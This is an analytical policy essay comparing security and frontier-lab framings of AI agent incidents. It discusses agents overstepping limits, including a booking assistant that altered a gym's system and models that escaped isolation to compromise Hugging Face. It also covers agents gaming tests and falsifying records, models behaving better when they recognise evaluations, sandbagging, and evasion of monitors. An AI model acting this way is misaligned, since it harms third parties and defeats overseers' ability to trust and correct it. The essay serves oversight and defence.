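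This solution has drawbacks. A narrow policy will miss routes that nobody foresaw, and agents are useful because they find such routes. A broad one, such as "agents must do only what the user intended", would make every misfiled document a security incident. Two companies with different policies would also count the same behaviour differently, which defeats the comparison Anthropic wants. The clause also doesn't distinguish between kinds of violation. It covers both an agent that evades a restriction and an employee who shares a password, though the first may call for a different model and the second for a reminder.

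The meaning of "lawful authority" is also open to dispute. It can be read technically, as whatever an agent's account allows, or purposively, as only what the person in charge wanted done. Security teams already apply the purposive reading to human insiders. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources about malicious insider activity, and a payroll clerk who sells salary records is not excused because her password gave her access to them.

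The clerk comparison fits honest misunderstandings less well. The clerk knows she may not sell the records, whereas the email agent received a request with two meanings. If authority depended entirely on what the user privately meant, a person who regretted an instruction could turn its result into an incident afterwards. A workable test would have to rely on evidence that existed before the action, such as the wording of the request, earlier instructions or a restriction on the account. Under that test, the agent in the salary case probably lacked authority, the calendar case depends on what the administrator had written down, and the email deletion remains an authorised mistake.

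Wrongful deletion also raises the question of integrity, since destroying messages the user wanted to keep is "improper" in the ordinary sense of the statute's word. That answers Anthropic's point that these harms are about actions rather than data. But the harm clause also requires that the loss occur without authority. An administrator who deletes the wrong folder has damaged its integrity, yet many companies would still send the matter to the help desk.

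Anthropic's letter gives another case, involving the notes that many agents keep for later use. An attacker may plant a false statement in a document so that the agent saves it, or the agent may save a mistaken inference of its own. Anthropic points out that when the agent acts on the note weeks later, the failure is the same either way. The planted note clearly meets the harm clause, since an outsider corrupted the agent's memory without authority, but the agent's own mistaken note comes from a system updating itself as designed. An investigator would have to trace the note to its source to know whether there had been an incident, and by then the source may no longer exist.

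Some commenters preferred to treat such failures as reliability problems. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Princeton researchers asked NIST for standard ways to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% (one failure in a thousand tasks) and 99.999%. This approach suits the email deletion, where a buyer can learn something useful from an error count without anyone settling what "authority" means. It suits the salary case less well, because an agent that gets around restrictions more reliably is a worse security problem.

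### The gym booking in Australia

In August 2026 a real case raised the same questions. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval in order to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo it.

The Australian Signals Directorate responded the next day, relying on ABC's report. ASD (2026) called the behaviour specification gaming and connected it to the warnings about goal misalignment that it had published with its Five Eyes partners in May. The label is slightly loose because the user got the classes they wanted, whereas the developers in the boat race did not get the result they wanted. The user had not approved the method, so "unintended means" describes the case better.

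The US legal definition is a useful test, even though US law does not govern an Australian gym. The gym's case easily meets the harm clause. Someone else's software altered the gym's records, which endangered their integrity, and the gym had authorised members only to book within a set period, not to change the period or edit the waiting list. The case probably meets the policy clause as well, if the booking rules count as rules on acceptable use. To classify this as an incident, the gym does not need to know whether the agent was gaming a goal, had misunderstood the request or was working for a thief.

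The user's position is different, because none of their own data was lost or exposed, the login worked as it should, and private individuals rarely have a security policy for an agent to violate. To the user, the assistant went too far. The policy clause also covers a "violation of law", so it could still apply if changing the gym's records without permission was illegal. Whether the user had a security incident would then depend on whether the agent had acted illegally toward someone else.

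Neither account neatly fits the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. The customer lost a chance to attend a class, which supports Anthropic's point that agents can do harm that data security does not describe. The altered list is evidence of the loss, but restoring it after the class would not help.

ASD gives different advice to users and to organisations like the gym. It advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when these affect other people or outside services. It tells organisations that provide online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly, and advises developers to scan their software and check users' identities properly. ASD treats the agent as an unreliable assistant in its advice to individuals and much as an intruder in its advice to organisations and developers. Both approaches are sensible,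 because the same agent played the first role for the user and the second for the gym.

Whether "no one attacked" is true can therefore depend on whose perspective we take. The user did not attack the gym, and nobody attacked the user. But the gym would have needed the same defences against someone who did these things on purpose, just as the maintainer Mythos 5 targeted needed to reject malicious code whatever the model believed about him.

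### What changes when an event becomes an incident

Congress and federal departments have built other rules on the definition. The *Definitions* section of the Department of Homeland Security's purchasing rules repeats both clauses for contractors. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, a federal fund that pays for help with serious cyber incidents uses Title 44's definition of "incident". If an agent damaged many organisations without an attacker, access to that money could depend on whether the damage counted as an incident.

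The U.S. Code's provisions on reporting by critical infrastructure use a slightly different test. They take their definition of a cyber incident from another section but exclude harm that is imminent and has not happened. If an engineer stops an agent at a power company just before it deletes customer records, the event might be an incident under Title 44, because the danger was imminent, but not a cyber incident under the reporting provisions. Such near misses would be among the most useful evidence about agents that overstep, since they reveal the behaviour before anyone is hurt.

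Inside a company, declaring an incident starts an investigation. Nelson and colleagues recommend preserving records, reconstructing the sequence of events and looking for root causes. They also tell organisations to notify customers, regulators or the police where the law or their own plan requires it. If the email deletion goes to the help desk instead, somebody may restore the messages and close the ticket without saving the agent's original instructions or the record of its steps. Those records offer the best chance of learning whether the request was ambiguous or the model tends to delete too much. The model's developer, who could correct such a tendency for every customer, may never hear of it.

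The definition also influences what a company tries to detect. A rule that flags stolen passwords will miss all three of Anthropic's agents, because their logins are valid. A limit on mass deletion might catch the first, but the calendar edit would look like ordinary office work, and the salary search like a series of permitted reads. To detect those two, a monitor would have to compare the agent's actions with the user's request and the account's restrictions. Anthropic suggests keeping such records in the harness, since every action passes through it. The monitoring tools would also need careful tuning, because an agent that works through hundreds of files in a minute may look abnormal even when nothing is wrong.

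Incident databases face a related choice between listing weaknesses and recording events. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among those asking for an extension of MITRE ATLAS and a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, the standard list of known software flaws. Both ATLAS and CVE start from a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Such a catalogue might include the gym's booking software if it let members change things they should not, but it might leave out the agent's readiness to make those changes, even though another agent running the same model could do something similar at a hotel or a clinic. A database of events would need at least three further fields: what the user asked for, what the agent was permitted to do, and whose rules it broke.

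### The term NIST added in October 2026

Seven months after the labs' complaints, NIST partly addressed the problem in joint guidance with the NSA and CISA. The guidance introduced the term "SI control incident" for a significant breach of an operator's rules that nobody told the agent to commit, which gives harm by an uncompromised agent an official name. But the guidance is for companies that train and test highly capable agents, and it does not replace the statutory definition. The U.S. Code still had the same two clauses as of May 2026, and only Congress can change them.

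Like the policy clause, the new term "control incident" depends on somebody's rules. It would cover the salary case if the HR system was off limits to keep pay secret and the company considered the breach significant. It could cover the calendar edit under similar conditions. It still would not cover the email deletion, because the agent had an instruction and broke no rule. The term only partly meets Anthropic's request for a vocabulary that describes what went wrong, because it distinguishes an agent's own overreach from an attack but not a misunderstanding from a habit learned in training.

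The new term also may not cover the gym case, because it concerns the rules of whoever operates the agent, and the agent broke the gym's rules. If the user never told the assistant to respect the booking period, it may have broken none of its operator's rules. The user would then have no control incident to report under the new definition, though the gym could still call the event a security incident under the old one.

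## Where the two threat models differ

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends $48,000 to the wrong bank account. The bank statement would look the same whether a fraudster, an employee or the agent's own training caused the payment. Security bodies and frontier labs would both want to prevent it, but they plan for different causes and have different remedies.

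### One wrong payment with four possible causes

The agent might have paid the wrong account for any of these reasons:

- A fraudster hid a line in an invoice saying that the supplier had changed banks, and the agent paid the fraudster's account.
- A dishonest employee, who is entitled to give the agent orders, told it to pay a "new supplier" whose account was his own.
- The finance manager wrote "pay Harris what we owe them", meaning Harris Freight, and the agent paid Harris Printing.
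- Training had rewarded the agent's model for clearing invoices without raising queries. A supplier's new bank details were still waiting for verification, so the agent paid an old account that now belongs to the supplier's former owner, and recorded the details as verified.

The company could filter incoming documents for planted instructions. It could restrict the agent to a list of approved accounts that it cannot edit, or require a second employee to release every payment. The lab that made the model could also change its training.

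| Cause | Input filter | Approved accounts only | Second employee's approval | Changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned invoice | Sometimes stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the employee checks the account | Makes it less likely |
| Dishonest employee | No effect | Stops it unless he can add to the list | Stops it unless the two collude | Little effect |
| Misread instruction | No effect | No effect, because both firms are on the list | Stops it if the employee knows which Harris is owed | Makes it less likely |
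| Habit of pleasing the grader | No effect | No effect, because the old account is on the list | Stops it if the employee looks beyond the agent's report | Can remove the cause |

A payment agent, unlike a mail summariser, needs more than read-only access, so its permissions can only exclude accounts that nobody has approved. Approval by a second employee can help in every row, but an employee who sees only the word "verified" will probably release the money. Of the four measures, only retraining addresses the cause of the learned habit. It could also fail, because the o3 experiments suggest that training can itself teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it.

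The Five Eyes agencies have their own payment scenario. In the Australian Signals Directorate's version, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity. Narrower permissions are the obvious remedy here. In a second scenario, which involves no attacker, several agents handle a payment together and the result is wrong, but nobody can tell which agent or design choice was responsible. Narrower permissions would not necessarily help in that case.

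### How Google DeepMind and Microsoft sort the causes

In their 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the risks of advanced AI into four kinds. In misuse, a user tells the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes such harm itself. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

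The dishonest employee is a case of misuse, and the confusion over Harris is a mistake. The learned habit counts as misalignment if the agent knows nobody wants the old account paid. If it has learned that any approved account will do, the habit is another mistake. The poisoned invoice is closest to misuse, although the fraudster is not the agent's user. A structural failure might involve payment agents at several firms, each reasonably trusting bank details passed on by another.

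Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where a person or a model is working against the developer, and leave mistakes largely to ordinary safety engineering. That is reasonable for researchers worried about catastrophe, but a company that has lost $48,000 has no reason to care less about mistakes than about misuse or misalignment. They also define misalignment more narrowly than the security agencies, whose definition includes misunderstood requests. If the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting only staging data, Shah and colleagues would call the deletion a mistake.

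Microsoft's AI red team tried to cover both communities' concerns in its 2025 taxonomy of agent failures. It classifies a failure as a security failure if it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as a safety failure if it harms users or society. Prompt injection through data is a security failure, while misinterpretation of instructions is a safety failure. The closest match for the learned habit is the safety failure in which an agent puts its objective ahead of its users' safety.

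Covering both groups in one document helps a company whose security staff would otherwise never read about the second. But Microsoft sorts failures by their effects, and one payment can have both kinds of effect. The false "verified" entry damages the integrity of the company's records, and the unpaid supplier may be unable to pay its own staff. An investigator couldn't tell from either label whether to narrow the agent's permissions or ask the lab to retrain the model.

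### Six points of comparison

The labs' frontier frameworks are policies for deciding how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying that framework's thresholds on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

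Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, dangerous acceleration of AI research and, in an exploratory section, models that might undermine human control.

The comparison below describes the usual emphasis on each side, and there are exceptions to most entries.

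| Point of comparison | Enterprise security guidance | Labs' frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Mainly attackers and insiders, with errors and misbehaving agents as further causes | People who misuse a very capable model, or the model itself |
| Assumption about the model | Attackers can fool it, and it makes mistakes | It may be able to deceive or evade the people overseeing it |
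| What is at stake | An organisation's data, money and services | Many deaths or billions of dollars in losses |
| Who can apply the remedy | Mostly the agent's vendor and the company using it | Mostly the lab that trains the model |
| What a test must show | Attacks rarely succeed and do limited damage | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or the safeguards are sufficient |
| What counts as a fix | The harmful route is closed and the damage is reversible | The evidence supports accepting the remaining risk |

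### The source of harm and the assumed model

OpenAI plans separate safeguards against a malicious user, who uses the model to cause severe harm, and a misaligned model, which causes the harm autonomously. Security guidance usually divides attackers into more classes. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's reply to CAISI, lists several, including people who write the web pages and emails an agent reads, suppliers of its components, attackers on the network, and insiders. The fraudster who poisoned the invoice belongs to the first class.

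They also recognise that harm can occur without an adversary, through model errors, faulty configuration, broken tools or failing infrastructure. The misread instruction fits this list, but the learned habit fits less well because the agent is doing what its training rewarded. The Five Eyes agencies are closer to the labs because they make behaviour one of their five groups of risks, alongside privileges, design and configuration, structure, and accountability.

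The two sides also expect different things of the model. The Australian Signals Directorate calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and wants organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks. But those frameworks depend on assumptions about people. Li and colleagues point out that desktop computers give users enough access to do considerable harm because most users act in good faith, punishment deters many of the others, and people work fairly slowly. An agent can make hundreds of payments before anyone checks the first one.

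OpenAI asks for evidence of the model's good conduct before relying on it. One claim it may accept is that the model applies human values in new situations and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. It is also studying whether models can undermine their safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that supervise them. In its governance framework, OpenAI defines three tiers of risk from losing control of a model. A model at the second tier can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning, and can hide flaws in software well enough to pass expert review. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory.

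### What is at stake and who can act

A loss of $48,000 could be serious for a small company but is far too small to count under the labs' frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework's threshold is much lower and includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

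That number is less absurd than it looks, because thousands of companies may run the same model. If a training flaw caused the model to misdirect payments at all of them, the total could be very large. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count those payments as a single incident.

The paying company can restrict the accounts, separate the employee who adds suppliers from the one who releases payments, and turn off the agent, but it cannot change what the model learned. The lab can change the model's training but does not know which Harris the company owes. The Australian Signals Directorate splits its advice in a similar way, directing its advice on deployment and operation mainly at vendors and operators, and its advice on development at developers and vendors. The development advice includes testing for specification gaming and including security constraints in the training goals. A company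 that only buys an agent can use such advice as a list of questions for the seller.

The labs' frameworks cover customers in much less detail. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. This process suits decisions about releasing a model. But a customer deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices unattended needs information about its own accounts and staff, which no lab framework contains.

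### Tests of resistance and tests of propensity

To measure resistance to the poisoned invoice, testers would give the agent, say, 1,000 invoices with planted instructions and calculate how often it paid the planted account, which is the attack success rate. Because the testers plant the instructions that cause these failures, the company could not use even a very low rate to judge the risk of the Harris mix-up or the learned habit.

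A test for the learned habit measures *propensity*, how readily a model does something when nobody makes it. Testers would give the agent ordinary invoices with unverified bank details and count how often it took the shortcut. The trouble is that the agent may recognise the test and behave better than it does at work. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × p

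where r is the share of tests it recognises and p is how often it takes the shortcut when it believes the invoices are real. Suppose that p is 5% and r is 90%. The test will report about 0.5%, or five cases in 1,000 invoices, while a company paying 1,000 real invoices of this kind would suffer about 50. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

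Recognising the test can also distort an attack success rate, because a suspicious model may resist planted instructions more firmly. This is less of a problem because the company wants the agent to be suspicious of instructions in an invoice during real work. Caution that comes only from suspecting a test gives no protection after the test ends.

Mallah (2026) goes further in *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's comment to NIST, arguing that no evaluation result is valid unless it controls for models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. He wants evaluators to observe agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions and look for any that gather more data or credentials than their tasks require. His rule is sound for good results, such as those of the newer Claude models that suspected a test in AISI's simulations. But it is too strict for bad results,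 because misbehavior is still informative when the model suspects a test, though an artificial scenario can exaggerate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

Security bodies know that agents may recognize when they are being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to vary the timing of tests and the presence of other agents. This would help if an agent recognized tests by either of those cues, but not if the test materials, such as invoices, looked fake.

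The labs' frameworks also rely heavily on capability tests, which measure what a model could do. OpenAI runs these with the best available tools on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. If the model may be deliberately underperforming, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, testers must overcome this or assume a cautiously high level of ability.

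This caution does not work well for propensity. Under the most cautious assumption, the agent takes every harmful shortcut it can, so no amount of good behaviour in tests could show that it is safe. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by accepting evidence that does not depend on the model's intentions. For example, a developer could show that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, or that its permissions prevent it from doing so. To test oversight, a red teamer can act as a misbehaving agent and see whether the monitors detect it. In the payment example, the company could enter a false "verified" record itself and see whether the second employee notices.

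### What counts as a fix

A security team has fixed the poisoned invoice problem once the agent can no longer pay an unlisted account. The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a case is uncertain, and that operators be able to restore a version known to behave well. These measures are good defences against the learned habit too, but they are not enough to fix it. Removing the old account from the list prevents one payment, but a model that has learned to avoid queries may find another shortcut. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version did not have the habit.

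The labs decide whether a problem is fixed by judging the remaining risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside OpenAI, but said the safeguards against misalignment were inadequate and criticized OpenAI for not stating a level of assurance. OpenAI gives examples of evidence but doesn't say what probability of failure would be too high, so an outsider could not tell when the safeguards had fallen short.

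OpenAI has since asked for more explicit arguments. Under its governance framework, it documents why it considers a risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to develop this documentation into safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard.

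Anthropic's policy has changed too, with a substantial revision in February 2026. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that the original version tied levels of ability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The July version has detailed provisions for risk reports, including how Anthropic chooses external reviewers and what their reviews contain. An outside reviewer could question Anthropic's reasoning about a catastrophic risk, but the paying company would not learn from the review whether its $48,000 mistake could happen again.

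### Real differences and differences of wording

Even with a shared glossary, the paying company still could not retrain the model, and a model could still recognise a test. The stakes also differ, but this comes partly from the choice of documents, because the labs wrote their frontier frameworks for extreme risks and handle smaller ones elsewhere.

Other differences are mostly in the wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists limits on credentials, internet access and files under "System Architecture", as safeguards against a misaligned model. OWASP would call these limits a remedy for excessive permissions. OpenAI's "misaligned model" category is also wider than its name suggests, since it covers models that act harmfully "due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". The agent with the poisoned invoice could therefore fall into this category, although its training was not at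 fault.

"Structural" is more misleading because both communities use the word. The Five Eyes agencies count a malicious payment tool that misleads every connected agent as a structural risk, but Shah and colleagues do not, because removing the tool would solve the problem.

The labs also run ordinary security programmes. An employee who redirected a supplier's payment at OpenAI would face much the same controls as one at a bank. OpenAI aligns its programme with ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and uses outside auditors. The programme protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of customer data, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires least privilege and zero trust for its most capable models and refers to NIST's catalogue of safeguards.

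The two threat models increasingly overlap inside the labs. OpenAI lists both sandboxing its models and screening staff among its measures against insider threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats misuse and misalignment together when it discusses models in public use. But OpenAI still has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, although some events belong in both.

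One such event involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this misaligned activity and uses it to argue for stronger cybersecurity and stronger safety standards. Hugging Face could improve its defences against any intruder, human or not, but only OpenAI could change the models' training and the controls around them.

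## Whether security framing leads to neglect of misaligned behaviour

Some critics fear that when governments and companies treat agents mainly as a security problem, work on the models themselves suffers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete", because a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through behaviour that no infrastructure control would prevent.

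Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A framing built on attackers leaves out harm that happens without one.
2. Security bodies frame their guidance on agents this way.
3. Companies and governments organise their tests, budgets and reports around the categories in that guidance.
4. Measures against attackers do not deal with misalignment.

If all four are true, misaligned behaviour will get less attention than it needs. Whether they are true depends a good deal on what "security" means.

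### Two senses of security framing

Suppose a hospital lets an agent manage its appointments. Training rewarded the agent for short waiting lists, so it starts cancelling the appointments of patients who have waited longest and falsely records that they asked it to. These cancellations fall outside security if the term means defence against attackers, because nobody has attacked the hospital. But if security means protecting systems and data whatever the cause, they are a loss of integrity that the hospital's security team should have planned for.

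Engineers were mixing these senses long before AI agents existed. In 2010 Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Claude Chaudet compared how different industries used "safety" and "security", and found that some people used the words to separate accidents from malice, while others used them to separate harm that a system does to its surroundings from harm that the surroundings do to the system. The hospital has a safety problem under the first distinction, because nobody meant any harm, but it has both a safety problem and a security problem under the second, because the agent harmed patients and damaged the appointment system.

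Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that managing AI risk requires both safety and security perspectives, and that inconsistent definitions of the two terms get in the way. William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT, whose methods the Five Eyes agencies recommend, advise designers to start by identifying the losses they cannot accept, then prevent those losses whether or not anyone intends them.

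The four-premise argument is much weaker when "security" has this protective sense. A framing that starts from damaged records includes damage by a misaligned agent, so the first premise no longer applies. The second premise is false of any guidance that uses the protective sense, as NIST did when it listed uncompromised models among the risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The fourth is also much weaker, because a control designed for any cause of damage protects against more than attackers. Only the third premise, about tests, budgets and reports, is unaffected, and if it is true, better categories should lead to better tests.

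Some misbehaviour falls outside both senses. Suppose the hospital's agent never cancels anything, but tells patients who write to it that their symptoms will probably pass and they don't need to book. The waiting list shrinks, every record is accurate and no data leaks. A patient with an early cancer could die as a result. A security team has no obvious reason to look for this, however broadly it defines its job, so a narrower version of the neglect argument still holds.

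The attacker-based sense, however, can cover more than it seems to. Research on AI control, a term that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2023, treats the model as the attacker, so a scheming model falls within a security team's remit. The hospital's agent fits less well because it is repeating what earned reward in training, not trying to defeat anyone. A team that plans only for a cunning opponent might test whether the agent hides what it did but never check whether patients had really cancelled.

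### How much of the guidance assumes an attacker

Replies to CAISI's 2026 request concentrated on attacks. Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection the "consensus #1 threat" in the comments they surveyed. But a security threat was likely to rank first, because CAISI had asked about security and NIST had particularly invited replies from deployers, developers and computer security researchers. The survey also covers only a small part of the docket. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 submissions, and Wallsten and Oh Lam counted a little over 80 as substantive.

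The software association BSA, by contrast, named four threats unique to agents in its comment, according to Cybersecurity Dive, only one of which involves hackers, the poisoning of data that an agent retains. The others are actions with real-world effects that need oversight, switching between tools in ways that make fixed policies hard to enforce, and behaviour too variable for rule-based controls. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the labs, also wrote about unpredictable behaviour and about complex behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. Apart from data poisoning, these concerns are more about unreliability than misalignment, but they do not depend on an attacker.

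The Five Eyes guidance contains five worked scenarios, one for each group of risks. They can be sorted by whether the failure, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell it, needs a malicious person:

| Group of risks | What happens | Needs a malicious person? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An intruder compromises a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's access | Yes |
| Design and configuration | An intruder compromises a scheduling component, then uses a support agent's stored authorisations to reach billing and refunds | Yes |
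| Behaviour | An insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs | Yes |
| Structure | A flaw in coordination overloads a group of agents, which then choose a "malicious or misconfigured" tool | No |
| Accountability | Several agents produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can trace the cause | No |

Three of the five scenarios require a malicious person. The structural scenario is harder to classify. Its tool goes on to inject harmful instructions and expose sensitive data, which sounds like an attack, but the agencies allow that somebody may merely have set the tool up badly, and the trouble begins before the agents choose it.

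The behaviour scenario is the most surprising of the five because it relies on a malicious insider, although its subject is how agents themselves may go wrong. An employee short of disk space could innocently ask the agent to clean up the logs and lose the same evidence. By making the employee malicious, the agencies draw the reader's attention to who may give the agent orders. A reader might restrict who can do so and still not ask whether the agent would delete logs unprompted if they slowed it down.

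Five scenarios are too few to characterise a whole document, and the text around them includes the research-based warnings about specification gaming and deception. The recommendations are also broader than the scenarios. The agencies advise operators to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, compare its current goals with an approved baseline, and check its reports against independent logs. They also recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get round its safeguards, monitors and human reviewers. A hospital that followed this advice would compare the recorded cancellations with the messages patients had sent and soon find the problem.

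OWASP's lists have a similar balance. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list. The list is less one-sided than this suggests, because those categories may also have other causes. TechRepublic summarised the entry on rogue agents as covering "compromised or misaligned agents". The guidance of 2025 and 2026 therefore names misalignment, but most of its examples show attackers, and readers often remember examples better than definitions.

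### Whether tests and budgets follow the categories

OWASP has built several resources around its categories. Its *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks. Another crosswalk connects the agentic Top 10 to the requirements of AIUC-1, the certification scheme that Sotiropoulos had mentioned in January only as a possible future mapping. OWASP also provides criteria for choosing a company to test AI systems. A buyer who uses all of these will get a certificate, a list of controls and a test report organised around OWASP's risks.

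The library's manual for red teams lists security, safety and robustness as its scope, but its phases include reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation and persistence, which are the stages of a break-in. A tester who followed them at the hospital would try to take over the appointments agent. It would be easier to find the false cancellations by leaving the agent alone for a month and then phoning some of the patients.

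Records of past failures also favour security flaws over misaligned behaviour. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on agent security and governance ranks software projects by published security advisories, with 57 for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. Advisories cover flaws in particular products, so they would rarely mention a model's tendency to falsify records. A team that bases its tests on past advisories will therefore test mostly for attacks.

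This makes it plausible that tests follow categories, but the evidence about what companies do is thin and mixed. In Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), 52% of organisations named exposure of sensitive data as their main security risk, far ahead of prompt injection. OWASP had ranked prompt injection first since 2023, so these companies had not simply copied its order. Data exposure is also defined by the loss, and covers a leak by a misaligned agent as well as one by a thief. But the survey was about security risks, so respondents had little reason to mention an agent that gives patients bad advice.

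Studies of the frameworks have mostly looked for security gaps. Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues audited three AI governance frameworks in 2025 and calculated that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework did not address 69% of the risks they identified. They were counting security concerns, so the figure can't be used to compare how well the framework covers misalignment and attacks. A more direct study would compare companies' test plans from before and after February 2025, when OWASP published its entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour. If the categories influence testing as much as the argument requires, tests for false reports by agents should have become more common.

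Organisations may also neglect misaligned behaviour simply because they have not yet put basic controls in place. Fogel, commenting on OWASP's new maturity model in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, said that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. Mallah calls permission limits and audit logs well understood in security but "severely underimplemented" for agents. Guidance has recommended both for years. A company that has not yet limited its agents' permissions is neglecting both attackers and misalignment, and a better list of categories may not change that.

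### Two views of what companies should report

The Future of Life Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, disagree about regulation, but both told CAISI that security guidance should extend to how agents behave. The Competitive Enterprise Institute called AI safety and AI security "inextricably linked" and praised NIST for looking beyond traditional cybersecurity to behavioural safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's comment, written by Mallah, focuses on the danger that an agent will pursue its own aims.

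They differ most on how companies should share what they learn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks antitrust law discourages rivals from cooperating. It wants the government to consider a safe harbour for joint work on safety and security, and to update a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement describes threat information mainly as technical signs, such as malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. The institute suggests adding, for example, patterns of indirect prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data.

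Both examples are attacks, although the institute took them from a request that also named specification gaming. If officials adopted only these additions, a lab could be fairly confident about warning its rivals of a poisoned web page, but less confident about describing how its own model had learned to falsify records. The broader safe harbour would cover both. Misalignment could drop out of the examples even if nobody at the institute opposed work on it, which is the mechanism the neglect argument describes.

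Mallah thinks self-interest is the obstacle. Because organisations have reasons to keep quiet, he wants mandatory but lightweight reporting of incidents above a certain level of capability or deployment. This is the more convincing explanation for why misaligned behaviour goes unreported. A company that reports an attack appears as a victim, but one that reports its own model's deception may appear to have sold a defective product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unflattering accounts of their models, so the incentive to keep quiet is not overwhelming. Smaller developers, which have no safety researchers to write such accounts, may disclose less.

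### What security measures can do about misalignment

Mallah's comment complicates the claim that measures against attackers do not deal with misalignment. He describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker being involved. He says the skills that let an agent navigate a large organisation would also let it get around the organisation's monitoring.

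Yet the controls he recommends first would be familiar to security engineers. He says permissions should cover only named actions and expire by default, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Logs should record the agent's plans and tool calls as well as its results, and an agent should need fresh human approval to start more than a set number of other agents. He allows AI monitors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive a person may be able to deceive another model, while a fixed rule outside the model "cannot be deceived because it does not reason".

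Companies worried about prompt injection reached nearly the same conclusion. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. At the hospital, this could be a rule that the appointment system accepts cancellations only with a code sent to the patient's phone. The rule would stop a hijacked agent and a misaligned one equally well because, like a read-only login, it works whatever prompts the request.

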